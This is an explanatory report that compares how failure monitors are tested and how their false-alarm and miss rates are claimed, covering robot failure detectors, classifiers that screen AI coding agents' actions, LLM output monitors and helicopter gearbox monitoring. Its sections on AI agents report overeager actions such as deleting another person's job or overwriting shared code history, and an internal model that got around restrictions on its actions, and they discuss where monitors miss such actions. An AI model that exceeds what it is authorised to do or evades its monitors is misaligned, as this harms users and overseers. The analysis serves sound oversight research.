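Each run in group B contributes only its worst moment, so the bound covers a whole run, not just a single time step.

### Why 19 successes give a 5% bound

The reasoning behind conformal prediction is easiest to follow with a constant threshold. Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. The robot then completes another successful run under the same conditions. Each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new run sets off a false alarm only if it contains that score, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

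With *n* successful runs, the tightest possible bound on the false-alarm rate is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 1% bound requires at least 99 successes. In their real-robot tests, Xu and colleagues based the margins of some thresholds on only 16, 13 or 10 successes, which allow bounds no tighter than about 6%, 7% and 9%.

The guarantee applies to a new successful run that is exchangeable with the successful runs used to set the threshold. The probability that such a run's score ever exceeds the threshold is at most the chosen false-alarm rate. "Exchangeable" means that the order of the runs carries no information, which in practice requires the same robot, task and conditions.

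The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have recorded. If the runs they recorded were unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. The true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 38% of thresholds set this way, and above 10% for about 14%.

Failures don't come into the argument at all. It would work just as well for random scores, with a recall of only 5%.

### What happened when the robots failed

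Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame from several parts. For their main controller, they ran each task 1,000 times under the original conditions and 2,000 times with the camera shifted 10 cm upwards partway through. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill, with 20 or 50 test runs in each setting.

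The researchers' main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. Random alarms would give 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use whichever score did best in each setting, which the researchers could identify only because they had failures to test on. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how the errors divide between missed failures and false alarms. A detector could reach 76% with a recall of 57% and 5% false alarms, or with a recall of 100% and 48% false alarms.

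The researchers also report an average of the same two rates for the RND score, weighted by how often the robot succeeds. If the false-alarm rate was near its target of about 5%, this average can be used to estimate recall under the original conditions.

| Simulated task | Failures in 1,000 runs | Recall of the RND score |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | about 20 | 90% |
| Passing a hammer | about 150 | 82% |
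| Putting a nut on a peg | about 100 | 65% |
| Assembling a frame | about 230 | 21% |

Detectors with the same kind of score and the same false-alarm target caught nine in ten failures on one task and one in five on another. Recall was lowest on the task the robot failed most often. Raising the false-alarm target to 20% would have brought recall on that task to only about half.

Changed conditions caused a different problem on the real robot. In one test, the towel started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another, the robot had to clean up with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. When the researchers kept the thresholds from the original conditions, most scores did worse, and some raised alarms on nearly every run, including the successful ones. The guarantee did not apply because these successful runs differed from the ones used to set the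 thresholds.

Xu and colleagues suggest setting a new threshold using successful runs from the changed conditions. This can restore the guarantee, but only if someone has noticed the change and recorded successful runs under it. They also point out that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. This may be right for a robot that works near people. But if evaluators could relabel a success as a failure because the monitor raised an alarm, any monitor's measured false-alarm rate could be made low.

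A change of conditions doesn't always have this effect, since the original thresholds still worked well after the simulated camera shift. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found large differences even within one kind of change. Their detector makes small random changes to the controller's weights and measures how much the resulting planned movements differ. They set thresholds on 50 successful runs from each of several groups of simulated tasks, then ran 6,000 tests in which the objects or surroundings had changed.

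When objects were in new positions, balanced accuracy was 90% on the tasks about spatial relationships but 61% on the tasks about handling different objects. An older score used for comparison, based on the distance from familiar observations, was higher for a failed run than for a successful one only 37% of the time on the object-handling tasks. Successful runs on those tasks tended to look less familiar than failed ones, so a monitor that treated unfamiliarity as a sign of failure would have done worse than chance.

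### Detectors with the same bound but different recall

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of detectors whose thresholds have the same guarantee. The researchers trained robots in simulation to pick up a needle and place a ring over a post, and a real surgical research robot to pull back synthetic tissue and insert a small tube called a shunt.

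Their detector uses a world model, a network that learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes over the next few frames, given the robot's commands. The score measures how far the actual change departs from the normal one. For each task, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score in 19 successful runs, which gives the 5% bound. They tested the detector on 80 new successful runs and 320 failed runs covering 20 types of failure.

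They gave several other scores the same treatment, so every row in this table has the same 5% guarantee.

| Score | Camera | False alarms in 80 successes | Recall on 320 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | Fixed | 1 | 1.6% |
| World model's uncertainty | Wrist | 0 | 4.1% |
| World model's prediction error | Wrist | 6 | 19.7% |
| RND (adapted) | Wrist | 2 | 42.2% |
| Main score | Fixed | 0 | 46.2% |
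| logpZO (adapted) | Wrist | 2 | 61.9% |
| Main score | Wrist | 2 | 95.6% |

Three of the detectors had exactly two false alarms each, but they caught 42%, 62% and 96% of the failures. Someone who had only the 80 successful runs could not have told these three apart, and might have preferred the uncertainty score on the wrist camera, which had no false alarms but missed 96% of the failures. That score came from the same trained world model as the best detector, and the two differed only in how the researchers turned the model's output into a number.

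The 95.6% is somewhat higher than the detector's typical recall. When Huang and colleagues trained the detector four times from different random starting points, recall averaged 93.4% and the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%. Recall also varied with the type of failure and with whether the failure occurred naturally or was caused by the researchers.

| Failures | Recall, wrist camera | Recall, fixed camera |
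|---|---|---|
| Grasping, such as a dropped needle | 96.7% | 24.4% |
| Positioning, such as a ring that misses the post | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Disturbed scene, such as tissue that moves | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Sensing or movement faults, such as blood on the lens | 99.0% | 55.0% |
| All natural failures (90) | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| All induced failures (230) | 98.7% | 56.5% |

The wrist camera gives a close view of the instrument's tip, where most of these failures happen. The main score detected 38 of 40 insecure grasps with the wrist camera and none with the fixed camera.

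Testing a detector on induced failures can overstate how well it catches natural ones. Natural failures made up 28% of the failures in the test, but 11 of the 14 that the wrist-camera detector missed. The researchers induced failures by, for example, overlaying drops of blood on the image or forcing the gripper open, which changes the camera view abruptly. A natural failure, such as a badly aligned ring, produces images much closer to those of a success. If most failures in use are natural, recall will be nearer 88% than 96%.

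### Setting thresholds on failures

Conformal prediction can also limit misses if engineers apply it to failed runs. In the simplest version, they record 19 failed runs, take the highest score in each, and set the threshold just below the lowest of these 19 numbers. A new failure of the same kind escapes detection only if its highest score is lower than all 19, which has a probability of at most 5%. This method doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. If one of the 19 failures looked almost normal, the threshold would have to be low enough to catch it, and many successful runs might also set off alarms.

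In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) built a control system around this kind of guarantee two years before FAIL-Detect. In one example, a simulated aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position from camera images. The network was trained on images from clear mornings, and when rain starts, its estimates become so poor that the aircraft runs off the runway. A monitor has to detect the poor estimates in time to switch to a fallback plan that doesn't need the camera.

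Sinha and colleagues set the monitor's threshold with examples of the degraded conditions, using a more elaborate conformal method that covers a whole trip. The examples would come from a few trial runs before a system moves somewhere known to be different, such as when an aircraft trained on American runways goes to Europe. The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of examples, not on the size of the neural network or the quality of the monitor's score, though a poor score leads to more needless fallbacks. They report few false alarms in their simulations. The approach doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to include in the trials.

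Even detectors trained on failures have often had guarantees only for successful runs. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) monitors vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. Engineers train its score on both successful and failed runs but set its threshold on successful runs alone, so its guarantee covers only false alarms.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds with limits on both false alarms and missed failures. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that takes the controller's internal activity as input. They trained it on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure instead of its aftermath.

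They also measure recall more strictly than the other studies, counting a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the time the mistake becomes apparent. This matters because a late alarm may be useless. Xu and colleagues found that an earlier detector, STAC, raised most of its alarms after a successful run would have ended, when a simple timer might have done as well. Huang and colleagues counted any alarm from the start of the failure onwards, and their alarms came about a second after the failure began, on average.

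To set a threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues choose a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early recall, then test 181 candidate thresholds on a mix of successful and failed runs. For each candidate, they calculate how likely its results would be if it violated either target. They keep the candidates for which this probability is very low, after correcting for the number tested, and pick the one with the highest early recall. With 90% confidence, the chosen threshold meets both targets on new runs of the same kind. If no candidate passes, the procedure gives no threshold.

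The researchers collected 3,180 labelled runs in simulation and used the 2,180 from their largest benchmark to test the guarantees. They divided these into training and test tasks in 14 ways, holding out individual tasks, combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as stacking. Each split had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for setting the threshold. For each false-alarm target, the table shows the highest early-recall target they could guarantee in at least half of the splits.

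| Maximum false-alarm rate | Minimum early recall | Splits with a threshold | False-alarm target met on unseen tasks | Recall target met on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

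On new runs of tasks it had trained on, the detector met both targets in every split with a threshold. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply, it met each target in 40% to 90% of those splits. These percentages are rough because each comes from at most ten splits, some of which share the same unseen tasks.

The targets are modest. To guarantee that the detector catches 65% of failures early, an operator would have to accept that it might alarm on half of all successes. On familiar tasks, the detector did better than its guarantees: with targets of alarming on at most 20% of successes and catching at least 35% of failures early, it alarmed on 10% and caught 58%. Much of this gap arises because the procedure had only about a hundred failures to work with and has to allow for the possibility that they were unusually easy to detect.

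For comparison, the researchers also set thresholds by ordinary conformal prediction, on successes alone. On familiar tasks, these thresholds met the false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of splits, and Podolinsky and colleagues warn that this can give a false sense of safety. But conformal prediction guarantees the false-alarm rate only as an average over possible sets of successes, and the average rates were very close to or below their targets. An operator who will use only one threshold may still prefer the 90% confidence.

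The difference was larger on unseen tasks. With a 20% target, the conformal thresholds gave an average false-alarm rate of 37%, compared with 15.5% for the two-target thresholds. The comparison somewhat favours the two-target procedure, because its average leaves out the seven splits in which it gave no threshold.

At false-alarm targets of 15% or more, the procedure gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 splits. A missing threshold is useful to know about before using a detector, but it doesn't show whether the detector is too weak or the examples too few. On the real robot, the researchers had only 12 to 14 successes for setting each threshold. This was too few to guarantee any pair of targets in at least half of the splits, so they tested the two-sided guarantee only in simulation.

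### A lower bound on positive predictive value

With a guaranteed maximum false-alarm rate and a guaranteed minimum recall, Podolinsky and colleagues can also guarantee that a certain share of alarms will be true. They put the worst permitted value of each rate into Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value ≥ (prevalence × minimum recall) / (prevalence × minimum recall + (1 − prevalence) × maximum false-alarm rate)

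About 58% of the runs in the benchmark were failures. If the false-alarm rate is at most 20% and early recall is at least 35%, at least 71% of alarms should be true. Across all pairs of targets, this lower bound ranged from 58% to 71%. On familiar tasks, the bound held in every split that had a threshold, and on unseen tasks it held in 70% to 100% of those splits.

A threshold set on successes alone can't provide this bound, because it guarantees no minimum recall to put into the formula.

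The high figures come from a benchmark in which the robot fails more often than it succeeds, and few people would deploy such a robot. If only 1% of runs failed, the same two targets would guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms were true.

### Are failures too varied to collect?

Xu and colleagues defend training without failures by arguing that there are too many kinds to collect. Even in the simple nut-and-peg task, a single controller failed in at least six ways. It dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted in one of three ways, or never picked it up. A detector trained on some of these failures might miss the others. Lee and Har add that collecting failures can be unsafe, and that the collected failures may not include those that occur under new conditions.

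The results of Podolinsky and colleagues partly support this. They averaged early recall over false-alarm rates up to 40%, a measure on which random alarms would score at most 20%. VLA-TuG's score fell from 68% on familiar tasks to 39% on entirely new skills, and SAFE's fell from 63% to 30%. A simpler detector, which compares the controller's internal activity with its activity during past successes and failures, fell from 71% to 16%. Learning from failures on familiar tasks may therefore be of limited use on new ones.

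But the one detector in this comparison that needs no failures for training, STAC, scored well below VLA-TuG on new skills, even after VLA-TuG's own decline. STAC, which checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, scored 25% on familiar tasks and 22% on new skills, a small drop from an already low score. The test put STAC at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had only 10 sample plans to compare at each step, while Xu and colleagues had used 256. The researchers also didn't test logpZO.

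The surgical study is the best evidence for the defence. Huang and colleagues' main score learned only from successes, yet with the wrist camera it caught at least 65% of the failures of each of the 20 types. A detector can evidently learn enough from successes to catch a wide variety of failures. But other scores that also learned only from successes caught almost nothing, and the researchers needed failures to find out which scores worked.

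The defence therefore justifies leaving failures out of training but not out of testing. The researchers who make it did test on failures, and Xu and colleagues tested their main controller on more than 3,000 simulated ones. A test on only some kinds of failure is still useful, as long as nobody assumes its recall holds for the others.

Failures become harder to collect as robots improve. In the FAIL-Detect study, the real robot failed to fold the towel in only two of 50 runs under normal conditions. At that 4% failure rate, it would take about 725 runs to collect 29 failures, the minimum needed to support a claim of 90% recall. Labelling them would cost little, since Podolinsky and colleagues had an AI model do it from video for about one cent per failed run. Most of the expense would be running the robot. Engineers can save time by causing failures on purpose, but they may then overestimate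 recall, as they would have with the induced failures in the surgical study.

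## Classifiers that screen the output and actions of AI systems

Companies whose AI agents work on customers' computers tend to measure a monitor's false alarms on real traffic, because they have a huge record of ordinary use. Researchers can let a laboratory robot drop a needle hundreds of times, but a company can't let its agent delete customers' files just to test a monitor. Companies therefore measure recall on a few real incidents or staged dangers, and sometimes they report no figure for it.

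### What the auto-mode classifier sees and decides

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software on a programmer's computer. Under manual approval, originally the default, it asks the user before changing a file or running a command. Users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in auto mode by default from 14 August.

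Most of the dangers the classifier should catch are "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", a computation on a shared cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's.

The screening has three steps:

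1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without reaching the classifier. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. Everything else goes to a fast first stage, which answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way.

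The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read. It checks each action against more than twenty rules about, for example, destroying data or sending it to outsiders, and then accounts for exceptions and what the user authorised. Anthropic also tried a version that receives only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

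### Three test sets

Anthropic tested the classifier on one set of ordinary actions and two sets of dangerous ones. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the error counts implied by the published rates (40, 9 and 57), on the assumption that the actions are independent.

| Test set | Source | Size | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
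| Ordinary traffic | Actions the agent took for Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Real overeager actions | Sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | 52 | 6.6% misses | 17% misses | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data theft | Generated attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses | 4.3% to 7.3% |

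The interval for real misses is 22 percentage points wide, about 85 times as wide as the one for false alarms, partly because the false-alarm rate is so close to zero. In relative terms, the highest plausible miss rate is nearly four times the lowest, compared with about twice for the false-alarm rate. Estimating the miss rate to within five points would take about 220 real overeager actions. These are slow to collect because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and record it.

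The 17% may also be too low, because Anthropic tuned the first stage and compared designs on the same 52 actions. The finished classifier probably performs better on those actions than it would on new ones. The 6.6% is also unexplained, because it doesn't match a whole number of actions out of 52. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The rates may be averages over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't say.

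Adding the second stage cut false alarms on the 10,000 ordinary actions from about 850 to 40, but it also made the miss rate two and a half to just over three times as high. Testing on the ordinary actions alone would have shown the 95% drop in false alarms but not the rise in misses.

### Were the ordinary actions safe?

Anthropic defines the false-alarm rate as the share of benign actions the classifier blocks, but doesn't say how anyone established that the 10,000 actions were benign. Its incident log records cases of agents working for its employees doing dangerous things. If Anthropic counted every block as a false alarm, the 0.4% rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier blocks.

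Assuming that all 10,000 actions were safe hardly matters for a claim that the classifier rarely blocks safe actions. Suppose that 10 of the actions were dangerous and the classifier caught 8. The other 32 blocks would be false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate would be 0.32%, so the published figure would be too high. The same assumption would invalidate a calculation of recall from the total alarm rate, for the reasons given earlier about mislabelled safe examples.

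The share of all queries that a monitor refuses becomes a less accurate estimate of its false-alarm rate as false alarms become rarer. Anthropic runs classifiers that screen conversations with its chatbot for harmful content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the latest version refused 0.05% of production queries, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The paper accurately calls this a refusal rate on production traffic, a term that covers both harmful and harmless queries. But in a post about the new version, Anthropic describes the predecessor's extra refusals as falling on "harmless queries". If one query in 5,000 were dangerous and both versions refused all of these, correct refusals would make up about 5% of the older figure but 40% of the newer one.

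Ordinary traffic also consists mostly of easy cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A system can therefore refuse professional chemists often even if its average false-alarm rate over all users is low.

The choice of what to count can change the rate just as much. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work freely. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox, 720 go to the reviewer, and the reviewer denies 7. The denial rate is therefore about 1% of reviewed actions, or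 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic doesn't say whether its own 10,000 include the file reads and edits that never reach the classifier.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI used requests that users had approved as their safe examples, and the automated reviewer approved 99.1% of them too. But people often approve dangerous requests. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one approval request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and 910 of them approved it. Using the testers' approvals as labels would have marked 86% of these dangerous commands as safe.

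### How far staged dangers stand for real ones

The classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of the synthetic thefts. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using synthetic examples, because theft and overeagerness are also different dangers.

Anthropic's review of the misses suggests that the synthetic set lacked cases where the user seemed to have authorized the dangerous action. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the shared history of the code, which the request didn't authorize. A generated attempt to send passwords to an unknown website usually doesn't follow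 a request that could be mistaken for permission. Similarly, the surgical robots' natural failures were harder to detect than the ones researchers had induced.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. It allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones, or 20%. Among the actions that the classifier itself judged, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. An AI model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Ji and colleagues caution that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorised. Both error rates evidently depend heavily on how the examples are chosen, and a user whose requests are often vague can expect worse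 results than Anthropic's.

OpenAI measured recall only on staged dangers because its internal traffic "undersamples" dangerous situations, as Trębacz and colleagues explain. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which text planted in a file or web page is meant to take control of the agent. On a third benchmark, it objected to at least one action in 96.1% of the runs. The researchers give no sample sizes, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals.

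The 99.3% recall covers three kinds of attack. Recall falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, though the researchers say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. They may be right, but evaluators can make almost any recall look high if they decide which dangers count after seeing which ones the monitor missed.

Anthropic's newer figures also come from staged dangers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment, a miss rate of 11% with an interval of about 9% to 13%. The interval is too narrow if the experiment used only a few different commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different ones it used. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic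 strengthened the classifier, but Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

These newer results have the opposite gap, because Anthropic published no new false-alarm rate with them. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on both tests. The closest available figure comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 screened actions would have about a 10% chance of a block even if every action were safe.

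Even staged examples may not work for testing whether a monitor catches a misaligned model, one pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic lists such a model among the possible causes of a dangerous action but says it doesn't currently see this in practice, and none of its three test sets covers it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, and that the proposed workarounds are useful but insufficient alone. A tester can instruct a model to deceive, but that model may behave quite differently from one that deceives for reasons of its own.

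### Comparing the classifier with the people it replaces

Anthropic argues that, even with a 17% miss rate, auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched off all approval requests. It concedes that auto mode may be worse for people who check every action carefully, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review where the stakes are high.

The experiment with paid testers compared them with auto mode on the same dangerous commands, so the comparison doesn't depend on how common such commands are in practice. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

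However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "approve". Some of the 52 real overeager actions are in the set because an employee refused them, which suggests that programmers can do better. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode catches blatant dangers better than inattentive approvers do, but it doesn't settle how auto mode compares with an attentive programmer on subtle ones.

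Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real cases of harm is an advantage, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if serious harm were just as common.

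### Stopping an answer partway through

The same problem arises when a monitor screens what a language model writes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple monitor that can stop an answer before it is finished. After each step, a second model, called a verifier, estimates the probability that the answer is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

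The researchers set the threshold by risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits an average error rate. Their main experiments limit false alarms, using answers labelled as safe. They choose the highest threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (safe answers + 1) ≤ target rate

With 99 safe answers and a target of 5%, for instance, the threshold is set so that at most four of those answers trigger an alarm. A stricter version keeps the false-alarm rate below the target with a chosen confidence level, but catches fewer dangers. Both versions met their guarantees in the experiments.

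This procedure does not limit misses, so the researchers measured recall separately, on answers labelled as unsafe. They show the results in charts, and *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives approximate values for a false-alarm target of 20%.

| Answers | Verifier | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model | Trained to check maths | 80% |
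| Maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model | Trained to check maths | 75% |
| FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless replies | Trained on the same dataset | 99.5% |
| Conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies | General safety classifier | 32% |

In the first two rows, "unsafe" means only that a solution is wrong. Another model labelled each solution by comparing its result with the known answer. This is much more reliable than assuming that ordinary traffic is harmless, but it works only where someone already knows the right answer.

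Random alarms would have had a recall of 20%, so the monitor in the last row did only moderately better than chance. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the verifiers, one of which was trained for exactly this task. They also replaced the maths verifier with the probabilities that Mistral-7B assigned to its own words, which required no extra computation. This reduced recall from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate of about 30%.

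Even when recall is similar, users can see very different shares of true alarms from one model to another. If the false-alarm rate is 20%, about 92% of alarms on Mistral-7B's solutions are true, because it got 74% of the problems wrong. For Claude Haiku, which got only 10% wrong, about 29% of alarms are true.

The researchers compared their monitor with e-valuator, an earlier method that uses the whole history of scores to estimate the Bayes factor in favour of the answer being unsafe. For a 5% target, one version raises an alarm when the factor reaches 20, because a correctly calculated factor has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high on a safe answer. In practice the factor is an estimate, and this version exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% targets.

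E-valuator caught 54% of the harmful conversations with testers, while the simple monitor caught 32%. The simple monitor raised its alarms earlier on average, after about 26% of the conversation instead of 55%. But each average includes only the harmful conversations that the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only obvious cases can look fast.

The same method can limit misses if researchers apply it to labelled unsafe answers, as with failed robot runs. When Schirmer and colleagues did this for the maths problems, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms. The false-alarm rate was higher for Claude than for Mistral, which they link to Claude's larger share of correct answers. That share can't directly affect a rate calculated only on correct answers. More likely, Claude gave fewer wrong answers for setting the threshold, or its mistakes were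 harder to spot. The researchers knew of no earlier monitor for language models with a guarantee on misses.

### Monitoring long-running agents without error rates

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. After the model got around restrictions on its actions, OpenAI paused access, trained it further and added a monitor. The monitor reviews whole sessions instead of single actions and can pause a session for the user to inspect. The paper gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate.

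OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. This is evidence about recall from dangers that occurred naturally. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, and even ten catches out of ten would be consistent with a recall as low as 74%. The model also didn't always repeat its misbehaviour in the replays, so the test may have included fewer dangers than replays. And since OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to such incidents, the test is weaker evidence about other kinds of danger.

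OpenAI adds that it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. If the number of sessions were known, this would put an upper limit on how often people notice such events. It wouldn't show how many the monitor misses, because people may miss the same events. The further training may also have made the model attempt fewer circumventions, in which case seeing none would be weak evidence about the monitor.

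These claims support restoring access inside the company, under monitoring and with the option of pausing again. A few replayed incidents are a more reasonable basis for that limited decision than for a public release. OpenAI also says it has kept tuning the system to reduce needless interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". The second stage of Anthropic's classifier greatly reduced false alarms but also increased misses, so OpenAI would need to measure recall again after each change to know that the safeguards had not weakened.

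## Aviation: vibration monitoring of helicopter gearboxes

A helicopter's main gearbox reduces the engines' fast rotation to the rotor's speed. One broken gear can bring the helicopter down, because the design leaves little room for backup parts. *Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)*, a reference article, traces gearbox monitoring to this weakness and to the high accident rates of the 1970s and 1980s. The North Sea fleet got its first monitors in the early 1990s. Damaged gears are rare, and nobody can test a monitor by flying a crew with a cracked gear, so aviation has decades of experience with the shortage of failure examples that makers of AI monitors now face.

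### From vibration to an alert

Sensors on the gearbox casing pick up the vibration of many gears, shafts and bearings at once. To isolate the vibration of one shaft, the software cuts the recording into pieces that each last one turn of that shaft, then averages them. Vibration that repeats on every turn remains, and most of the rest cancels out.

The software then reduces the averaged signal to a set of numbers called condition indicators. One measures vibration that occurs once per turn of a shaft, which rises when the shaft is out of balance. Another measures vibration at the frequency with which gear teeth meet, which is 1,000 times a second for a 20-tooth gear turning 50 times a second. Others respond to sharp knocks, which a damaged tooth can cause.

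The simplest systems raise an alert when an indicator crosses its threshold. Engineers may set the threshold from fleet experience, or the system may learn it from the helicopter's own early readings. But if the gearbox was already abnormal when learning began, a system with a learned threshold will classify it as normal.

*Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), 2012) describes a case in which a vibration monitor missed a cracked gear. In 2002, engineers removed a Super Puma's gearbox after a detector found a metal chip in it, and discovered a large crack in a gear called the bevel pinion. Several indicators had been changing, but the monitor had raised no alert. This kind of crack doesn't normally release metal, and the engineers found it only because a secondary crack happened to shed a fragment.

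The CAA had also commissioned tests in which two manufacturers ran gearboxes with deliberately damaged parts. It concluded from these tests that monitors needed to warn earlier and to detect falling indicators, which an upper threshold would never catch, as well as rising ones.

### Fitting a model to unlabelled gearboxes

The CAA then funded a five-year project, with partners including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to detect faults with machine learning. GE Aviation built the system using data from Bristow Helicopters, which flew 15 AS332L Super Pumas. The engineers couldn't train a model to recognise faults because there was no large collection of labelled faults. They had plenty of data from gearboxes that were probably healthy, but repair shops rarely reported what they found inside, so the data contained an unknown number of faults.

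The engineers built models for 35 parts of the drive system, in four steps:

1. The software removes impossible readings and isolated spikes. For some models it also subtracts the gearbox's own running median, so that the model responds to changes.
2. It describes the fleet's readings as a mixture of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, deliberately using more clusters than the data seem to need.
3. It checks how well each cluster describes gearboxes in general, and deletes those that do so worst. Engineers choose how much of the data's influence to remove. They would normally remove 1% or 2%, but chose 8% here because faulty sensors were so common.
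4. It scores each new reading by how well it fits the remaining clusters. A poor fit triggers an alert.

The third step lets the model learn from data that nobody has checked, but it depends on faults being rare and confined to a few gearboxes. The CAA acknowledges that with enough bad data, the model will classify that data as normal.

A later version converts the score into a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1 and raises an alert at 0.9. The engineers derived this scale from outliers simulated from the model of normal data, so a value of 0.9 describes how extreme a reading is. It doesn't mean that 90% of gearboxes with such readings are damaged. Nobody could check whether these values match actual rates of damage without a good number of damaged gearboxes.

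### One confirmed crack and two trials

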